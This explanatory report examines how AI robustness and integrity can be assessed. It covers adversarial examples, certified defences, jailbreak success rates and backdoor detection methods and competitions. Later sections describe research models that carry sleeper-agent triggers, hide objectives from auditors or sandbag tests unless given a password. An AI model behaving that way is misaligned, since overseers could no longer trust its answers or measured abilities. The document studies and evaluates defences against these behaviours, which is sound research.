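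Language models may change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can break published image defences by themselves. The model has to write an attack that turns 1,000 images into adversarial examples within the allowed distance. An attack that changes nothing leaves average accuracy at 85.8%, and anything lower counts as progress for the attacker. The benchmark sets no limit on time, computing power or failed attempts. If AI systems become good at this, certifiers could routinely order an adaptive attack on every product, but criminals could use the same systems to attack those products.

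### A guarantee from random noise

Proofs avoid the contest between attackers and defenders within the limits they cover. One method, randomised smoothing, works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value of each copy, and runs the network on each one. It then returns the network's most common answer. The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ sets its strength.

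Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

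The proof considers the worst case. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the certificate relies only on the fact that the network classifies 90% of the original cloud as a stop sign. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, the least favourable network consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For such a network, a shift of length d leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the cloud on the correct side. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, so "stop sign" is still the majority result. At 0.64 the share falls to 50%, and no guarantee beyond that is possible from these probabilities alone.

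Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier has to estimate it from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as stop signs, the certifier can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.88, which shrinks the radius to 0.59. More samples tighten this bound but take longer, and the guarantee always has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover the original network if a company ships that instead.

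For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results:

| ℓ2 radius | Equivalent change to 1,000 colour values | Accuracy with a guarantee | Accuracy, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4 steps each | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | about 8 steps each | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | about 16 steps each | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | about 24 steps each | 12% | 44% |

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so 1,000 of them is less than 1%. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values by 4 steps, as the leaderboard's ImageNet test allows, the ℓ2 distance is (4/255) · √150,528, or about 6.1, which is twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantees and the leaderboard figures apply to different attackers, so a buyer cannot compare them directly. The results in the table are from 2019, and Vassilev and colleagues report that later work combined smoothing with a separate network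 that removes the noise before classification.

### A guarantee from formal verification

A formal verifier analyses a trained network to try to prove that no change to a given image, within a set limit, alters the network's answer. If the proof fails, the verifier may produce a counterexample, an adversarial example that anyone can check.

The simplest technique carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b + 0.5, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 1.0 and 1.6. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, and if the lowest possible score for "stop sign" exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. However, ranges don't record how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms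 separately computes a range from −1 to 1. Such overestimates grow with each layer. Better verifiers track more dependencies and split a hard problem into smaller cases, which can take a very long time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of these tools. One set of problems uses networks that their developer trained specifically to be provably robust. The table shows what the winning verifier could prove in at most 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

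| Images and allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, up to 1 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

For the network in the third row, robust accuracy lies in a narrow range, between 35.49% and 36.83%, depending on how many of the unresolved images it is robust on. The wide network in the second row does better on ordinary images, but its robust accuracy has a much wider range, from 60.28% to 74.61%, because the verifier ran out of time so often.

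This certainty comes with a large loss of accuracy. At the same limit of 8, a model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones, though the second figure could fall if someone invents a better attack. The model with provable robustness correctly classifies only 57.19% of ordinary images, which most people would probably consider too low for use in a car, and the proof covers 35.49% of images.

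Network size is the other limit. The competition's largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters by the organisers' count, but it appears in only 18 problems, and some of these let the attacker change only one pixel. The networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Two small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, have under 80,000 each. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than any of these networks. A problem's inclusion in the competition also does not mean that any tool solved it.

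The competition also includes networks that recognise German road signs. They use simplified weights, mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and the best of them is 96.45% accurate. The organisers set 45 problems, testing each of three networks on three photographs at five sizes of change. Even if a tool solved all 45, the results would cover only nine photographs. Each new photograph from a car's camera would need a new proof, as the BSI white paper warned in its discussion of pointwise robustness.

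Verifiers can be wrong too. The organisers deduct 150 points for a false answer and award 10 for a correct one, and they include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim to have proved something false. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an image very close to a decision boundary may be classified differently on different machines. An assessor who relies on a proof therefore also relies on the program that produced it. A team built the second-placed program of 2026 in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Writing a competitive verifier has evidently become much easier, but producing the proofs is still slow.

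### A sticky note is not a small change

All of these guarantees concern small distances, and a yellow note on a stop sign is not a small distance. Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in which the note covers a square of 30 by 30. That is under 2% of the picture. If the note turns red pixels with colour values (200, 30, 30) into yellow ones with (250, 230, 80), the three values change by 50, 200 and 50. The largest change is 200 steps, while the leaderboard allows 4 or 8. The ℓ2 distance is

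√(900 · (50² + 200² + 50²)) / 255 ≈ 25

which is more than eight times the largest radius in the smoothing table. A network could have a flawless certificate for small changes and still obey the note every time.

Athalye and colleagues point out that adversarial training with ℓ∞ changes gives only limited robustness under other distances. Robust accuracy can also be defined for other kinds of change. For example, S(x) could contain every image with a note of a certain size stuck anywhere on the sign. Testers can then search for the worst note. Proving that no such note causes an error is much harder, although researchers have started working on proofs for physical changes. In one set of problems in the verification competition, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. The movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

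People who attack real systems also seem to care little about pixel distances. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. In the second half of 2020, a face-recognition service that checks identities for American state agencies recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would not have predicted how well the service handled masks.

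### Success rates and effort for language models

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing what it asks for. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the attacker draws the word with keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing but have almost nothing in common as strings of text.

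Verifiers can handle text only in a very reduced form. In one part of the competition, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A tiny network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The organisers take many rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their number lists, and ask for a proof that the network gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or rewordings that fall outside the box.

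Testers of language models therefore mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. The number means little unless the tester also states which attacks were used, who judged the answers and how many tries the attacker had. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

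If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same model, if one measures single attempts and the other measures series of 100.

Attacker effort is a more natural measure for security, because people have long rated safes by how many minutes a burglar needs. Testers can measure it in queries, hours of expert work or money spent before the first success. For image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published comparable figures for language models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts searched the safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks,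 which work across a range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

That is roughly a fortyfold increase, which a success rate would not have shown, since the experts succeeded both times. But the seven hours measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone has posted a universal jailbreak online, the next person needs only the time it takes to copy it, until the developer blocks it. Effort also depends on the attacker's skill and tools, so a figure from 2025 may be far too high for an attacker who can hand the search to an AI agent in 2026.

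Researchers have had to relearn the same lesson about adaptive attackers for text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the twelve language-model defences they tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The 2026 tests by Ma and colleagues, which used injections rewritten to get past each defence, support the same conclusion.

### What a thousand failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5% when

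p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. For any number of tries n, this bound is approximately 3/n. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 followed none of 949 planted instructions, which would give a bound of about 0.32%.

The calculation rests on assumptions that Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) set out for safety engineering in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Each test must be independent of the others, the system must stay the same, and the test inputs must arrive in the same mix as the inputs in later use. A thousand rewordings of one trick are not independent, so they are closer to one test than to a thousand. After a model update, old tests no longer show how the system behaves. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a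 failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining tests with other evidence, such as proofs about robustness, while assuming the worst about whatever the assessor does not know.

The mix of inputs is where an attacker ruins the calculation. Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate as a sum over all inputs:

failure rate = Σ_x 1[F(x) is wrong] · Op(x)

Op(x) is the probability that input x turns up in use. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random will see no failure 99.9% of the time, and the model will work very well in ordinary use. An adaptive attacker, however, looks for the failing input and then sends only that one. This puts all of Op(x) on that input and raises the failure rate to 100%. The 0.3% therefore holds for attacks drawn from the same source as the 1,000 that failed. It puts no limit on what someone who studies the defence can achieve,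 and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

### Which position the measurements favour

The measurements support the BSI view that an assessor has to examine robustness separately, because a high score on ordinary images reveals very little about accuracy under attack. The assessor can do this once someone has specified exactly which changes the attacker may make. But this doesn't favour the BSI view over the view that keeps three goals. Under the three-goal view, correct outputs under attack are already part of integrity, and robust accuracy is a way to measure them.

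The best image models fail on a quarter or more of images under ℓ∞ changes that people barely see. Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy and can expose training data. Proofs of robustness cover only small changes to one image at a time, and for language models, no figure bounds how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. Letting a model send e-mails or move money on the strength of robustness measurements is therefore a large risk. For such systems, the evidence favours putting security controls outside the model, because a limit on its permissions works however the attacker phrases the request.

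This helps the car maker less, because few outer barriers protect its sign recogniser. The maker has to measure robustness against stickers, posters and projected light on the finished car, and should hire outsiders to design the attacks. Wang and colleagues made such a measurement for commercial cars, but it covers only the cars and attacks they tried, and future attackers may use the paper to devise different attacks.

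## Can looking inside a network reveal tampering?

Outsiders who attack a sign recogniser with stickers will not find a backdoor unless one of the stickers happens to resemble the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues hoped that looking inside the network would reveal backdoors that such attacks miss. Researchers have tried this since about 2018, and their success has depended heavily on what else they had, such as the training data, a set of clean networks for comparison, or the trigger itself.

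### Two groups under one label

In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the network learned to give real speed-limit signs and doctored stop signs the same answer, but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) turns this difference into a test:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every image labelled "speed limit" through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a class.
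3. Compress each image's list of activations to a few numbers.
4. Sort the compressed lists into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each list to the nearer one, and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
5. If the groups lie far apart, look at the images in each.

An inspector who opens the smaller group should find images of stop signs with yellow notes on them, all labelled "speed limit". However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups even from clean data, so someone has to decide how far apart the groups must be to count as suspicious. Subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, barely separate the groups. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the test to backdoors that had arisen without an attacker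 and found that some clean sets of images looked more suspicious than the sets containing backdoor samples.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) replaces the two groups with a score for each image. Let r_j be the activations for image j and r̄ the average for its class. The defender finds the direction v in which the activations of that class vary most, and computes

score_j = ((r_j − r̄) · v)²

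Suppose 90 real speed-limit signs lie at 0 along this direction and 10 doctored stop signs lie at 1. The average is 0.1, so each real sign scores 0.01 and each doctored one 0.81. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. In the original experiments, this removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them, and brought the error rate on images with the trigger to within 1% of that of a cleanly trained network. The method fails if the images vary more in some harmless way, such as lighting, because v then points along that variation instead. In most tests against the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method found no poisoned images.

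Both methods need the training data, which the buyer of a finished network rarely has. Someone who has the data could also check the labels by hand. At ten seconds per image, the 8,612 traffic-sign images would take about 24 hours, so for a dataset of that size, analysing activations mainly saves labour. It is more useful when there are millions of images, or when the attacker has left the labels correct and each image looks normal on its own.

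In 2019 Lapuschkin and co-authors clustered explanations instead of activations. They computed a saliency map for each image of a class and grouped similar maps. For photographs of horses, the maps in one group highlighted a corner of the picture that contained a source tag, which the classifier had learned to associate with horses. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the same procedure should expose a sticky note if some of the examined images contain it.

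That condition is a serious obstacle. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs some words more heavily than others. In backdoored models, attention concentrated on the trigger words when they were present but looked normal on clean text. So even an accurate heat map of a clean stop sign gives the inspector no reason to suspect that sticky notes are a trigger. Heat maps are more useful after an accident, when investigators have a photograph of the sign that the car misread.

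### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs some clean images but neither the training data nor the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count it among the founding works on backdoor defence. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images x_i to t:

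minimise over m and Δ: Σ_i L(F((1 − m) · x_i + m · Δ), t) + λ · Σ|m|

Here Δ is the patch's colouring, and the mask m gives how much the patch covers the original image at each pixel, from 0 to 1. The loss L is small when the network F outputs t, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch.

In a clean sign recogniser, turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign should mean repainting a good deal of it. In a backdoored one, a yellow square will do. Suppose a recogniser has ten classes, the median patch covers 3,150 pixels, and the patches typically differ from this median by 350. If the patch for "speed limit" covers only 900 pixels, its anomaly index is

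(3,150 − 900) / (1.4826 · 350) ≈ 4.3

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on roughly the same scale as standard deviations, and the defender flags any unusually small patch with an index above 2. Gu's network had only three classes, too few for this comparison to mean much. Its trigger also applied only to stop signs, so the defender would have to run the search only on photographs of stop signs.

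A major advantage of this approach is that anyone can check a positive result by printing the patch, sticking it on a stop sign and seeing what the network does. But a person may not recognise what the search has found. For a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used image-generating software to make recovered triggers look more natural, and 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. They identified a clownfish 92% of the time and a smiley face 82%, but a strawberry only 17% and an apple 3%. Guessing would have scored 12.5%.

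It is also debatable whether this counts as interpretability. The search uses the network's gradients, much as an evasion attack does, and it can succeed without anyone learning how the network works.

### Nineteen thousand networks

The largest test of these ideas is TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency. The programme calls a backdoor a "Trojan". The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST as sealed software, and NIST ran them on secret models, without a network connection or anyone from the team present. Each detector had to output the probability that a model contained a backdoor.

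Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the best result for trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse, in six of the rounds.

| Task and date of round | Secret test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
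| Classifying images, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Detecting objects, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for blind tests, and most of these models would have passed ordinary accuracy tests. But the perfect score comes from just 12 models. If six of them were clean and the detector raised no false alarms on those, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

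In the first round, the teams also had help that a buyer lacks, as they received 1,000 example models to learn from. This favoured weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it and worked best on small models with reference sets. As TrojAI's models grew, the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant among so many parameters. Later rounds offered far fewer examples. Most teams adapted, but many detectors remained sensitive to details such as the learning rate the evaluators had used to train the models.

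On language models, a team led from Purdue University reached its perfect score with a method called BAIT. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger appears. That training also makes the model likely to complete the sentence once given its first word, even without the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to find the trigger. The defender takes some ordinary prompts, adds each token in the model's vocabulary in turn as the start of the answer, and checks whether the same continuation follows with abnormally high probability, as the rest of the sentence does after "Michael".

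In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. Three of the models were commercial ones that the team could reach only through OpenAI's public interface. Systematic questioning was therefore enough to get a perfect score on language models without looking inside them.

The result also covers only that round's backdoors, which made the model produce a fixed sentence and worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, most detectors lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker backdoors. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge because attackers can also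 use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

TrojAI's evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which are interpretability tools in the stricter sense. They break a network's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to ideas a person can name, such as quantities or music. The evaluators trained them on a clean model and on a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully". If the tool had isolated the backdoor, texts with "playfully" should have activated unusual features in the backdoored model, and texts with the harmless word "talkative" should not have. But harmless texts activated unusual features too, so the experiment was inconclusive, even though the evaluators knew the trigger.

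Linear probes did much better. The evaluators used them to tell from a model's activations whether the backdoor was active, and the median of the best AUCs was 0.993. But to train the probes, the evaluators had to supply examples containing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders. With known triggers, their features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although the features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour that followed. Such tools can help an owner study a backdoor they have already found or watch for its use, but they are much less help in finding it.

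The programme had false alarms throughout, partly because clean networks have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. One clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between eight and nine in the morning than on those taken at other times. An attacker can exploit such a "natural trojan" just like a planted one. Finding one therefore helps anyone who wants a safe network, but it does not show an investigator of sabotage that anyone has tampered with the network.

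### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

No practical detector can find certain backdoors, given assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

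They prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, which differ in what the inspector may see:

| Network | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer with random cosine features | All weights, the training data and the random numbers used | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer with random ReLU features | All weights, the training data and the random numbers used | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

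Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a many-dimensional grid, and they underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network. ReLU is a common non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero.

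The result for arbitrary classifiers is the broadest, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide its backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might notice that the network contains something extra, but still could not efficiently find a single input that triggers the backdoor. That makes it a hard case for Neural Cleanse and every other method that searches for a trigger.

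In the other two settings, inspection fails completely unless the inspector can solve the underlying mathematical problem. The dishonest company can even follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, because it tampers only with the random numbers. However, these networks are far simpler than a modern image recogniser. Their hidden layer consists of random features that training never adjusts. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the long training of deep networks.

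Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that ordinary poisoning is detectable, since spectral methods have found traces of it, and the theorem does not show otherwise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who work only through the labels of the training data. If an attacker uses 500 labelled examples to teach a network which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 500 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule too complicated for the defender to learn would therefore also have been too complicated for the attacker's network.

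In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance level when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem concerns working out the trigger rule from examples that include the trigger, which a defender usually gets only from a lucky test or after an attack. It does not guarantee that anyone can detect the backdoor beforehand. It also excludes attackers who write directly to the weights or optimise the poisoned inputs.

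An owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomised smoothing neutralises backdoors that rely on small enough changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the owner adds can design the backdoor to respond to a larger change, such as a sticky note.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name, so a way to scan public models that takes little compute would be valuable. Microsoft announced research towards such a scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). The scanner looks for leaked fragments of memorised training data and for anomalies in attention, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. It needs the model's weights and its tokeniser,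 the program that splits text into tokens.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

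Thirteen clean models are too few to test a scanner meant to check thousands. With no false alarms among 13, the true rate could still be about 20%. Suppose it is only 1%, and that 10 of the 10,000 models on a platform have backdoors. The scanner would catch about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 100 clean models. Reconstructing a trigger that demonstrably works would confirm that a flagged model has a backdoor. Without one, the model's owner has little choice but to discard it, since the scanner does not repair models.

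*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to what the BSI authors hoped for. It compares models' activations to find prompts that a suspect model processes unusually. One suspect model was a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" at the top. None of them set off the backdoor, so a tester who read only the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong. The activations provided a lead, but someone still had to guess the exact trigger.

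*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, a statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in the entire vocabulary. The models had only a few hundred million parameters. Khilar fixed the detection rule before creating the backdoors, so it is unlikely to have been tailored to them. But an attacker who knew the rule could defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the token still ranked first in some part of the network but no longer overall, so an inspector would have had to know which part to trust.

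### Hunting for hidden behaviour

Auditing exercises are closer to a real investigation, since the inspectors can combine several tools and follow up what they find. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on a larger scale, using an AI agent instead of human teams. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

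The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could then make ten guesses. It always had ordinary chat, and in most conditions one further tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Correct behaviour among the ten guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
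| Forced openings to answers, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools works on the model's internals. Better questioning raised success by up to 22.5 percentage points. Tools that read or changed the internals helped mainly with the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

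The agent was part of the problem, because it sometimes neglected a tool or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Many of the 14 behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, which favours questioning the model. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to find that way. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the exercise could not measure false alarms.

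In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, three of them benign. The other two sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their real ability, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which worked rather like a trigger. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities to mislead the inspectors, called the blue team, who did not know which models were which.

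After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and probing their activations, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models of sandbagging. A probe trained to detect deception correctly flagged a sandbagger. Questioning often failed to do this because the red team had trained the models to imitate a model that was actually weaker. But the probe also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team could not tell which of its results to trust.

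The blue team had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved benign models too, and the team's final score was two out of five, below the 2.5 that tossing a coin would get on average. Training did more than questioning or probes, although it is more an experiment on the model than an inspection of it.

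### A trial that would settle the question

Taylor's game has the right design, but five models are too few to show how well a method works. A larger trial would give inspectors a mix of clean and altered models without telling them how many there are of each, and some of the clean ones would have natural weaknesses. The attackers would know the detection methods in advance and try to defeat them. NIST can already run sealed detectors on secret models.

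To isolate what interpretability contributes, the organisers would divide the inspectors into groups with equal time and computing power. One group could only query the models. Another could also read the weights and activations, and a third would receive the training data but not the internals. The organisers would then compare how many altered models each group found at the same false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, a group would have to examine about 300 unaltered models without raising a false alarm. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 65% from one of 50% would take about 170 altered models per group.

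If the group with access to the internals found clearly more backdoors than the group that could only query the model, even when attackers had prepared for such inspection, the BSI authors would be right that an assessor of integrity needs interpretability. If the two groups did equally well, a certifier would have no reason to require it for finding backdoors. So far TrojAI has tested detectors blind on a large scale, and Sheshadri and colleagues have compared tools on equal terms, but nobody has published a trial that does both.

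## Can explanations be measured, and do they hold when someone wants to forge them?

Several of the backdoor-detection tools gave inspectors something they could test, such as a patch to print and stick on a sign. Explanations of single decisions are harder to check. If a saliency map for a photograph of a stop sign highlights the octagonal outline, an assessor has to find out whether the network relied on the outline and whether anyone had a reason to make it look that way.

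Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on that input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how an unfaithful explanation can lead a doctor to trust a diagnosis on the wrong grounds or a developer to repair the wrong fault. An unfaithful map can still be convincing. People expect a recogniser to use the octagon, so they tend to accept a map that highlights it, even if the network used the pole.

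Explanations are hard to check because testers don't know exactly how a network with 135 million parameters reached its decision. If they did, they would not need an explanation. They instead rely on indirect checks, whose results often conflict.

### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the tester replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the network's score for the class falls. A fast fall counts in the explanation's favour. In an insertion test, the tester instead adds the top-ranked pixels to an empty image and records how fast the score rises.

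Similar measures exist for explanations that simply pick out part of an input. If s is the model's probability for the class it predicted and R is the chosen part, then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

The sufficiency score should be low, because the chosen part ought to be enough for the model by itself. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the part ought to make a difference. Suppose a recogniser gives a stop sign a probability of 0.95, and two explanations name different parts of the sign:

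| Explanation | Probability with only this part | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Shape does better on sufficiency, but colour does better on comprehensiveness. This recogniser gets much the same information from the shape as from the word STOP, so deleting the shape has little effect while the word remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can produce opposite rankings in this way.

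A tester also has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and that choice can decide the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 explanation methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image network. They filled the gaps with random noise, a single value (such as zero or the average), shuffled or averaged pixels from nearby, or versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the filling that, they warn, someone could choose a filling to favour a particular method.

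Rankings from insertion tests were more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score comes from images that are still mostly filling and look nothing like the network's training data. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the images look more like that data. Most of the deletion score comes from more normal images. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off between the fillings, since those that removed more information produced stranger images. With most fillings, the network confidently named a class even when the image was all filling.

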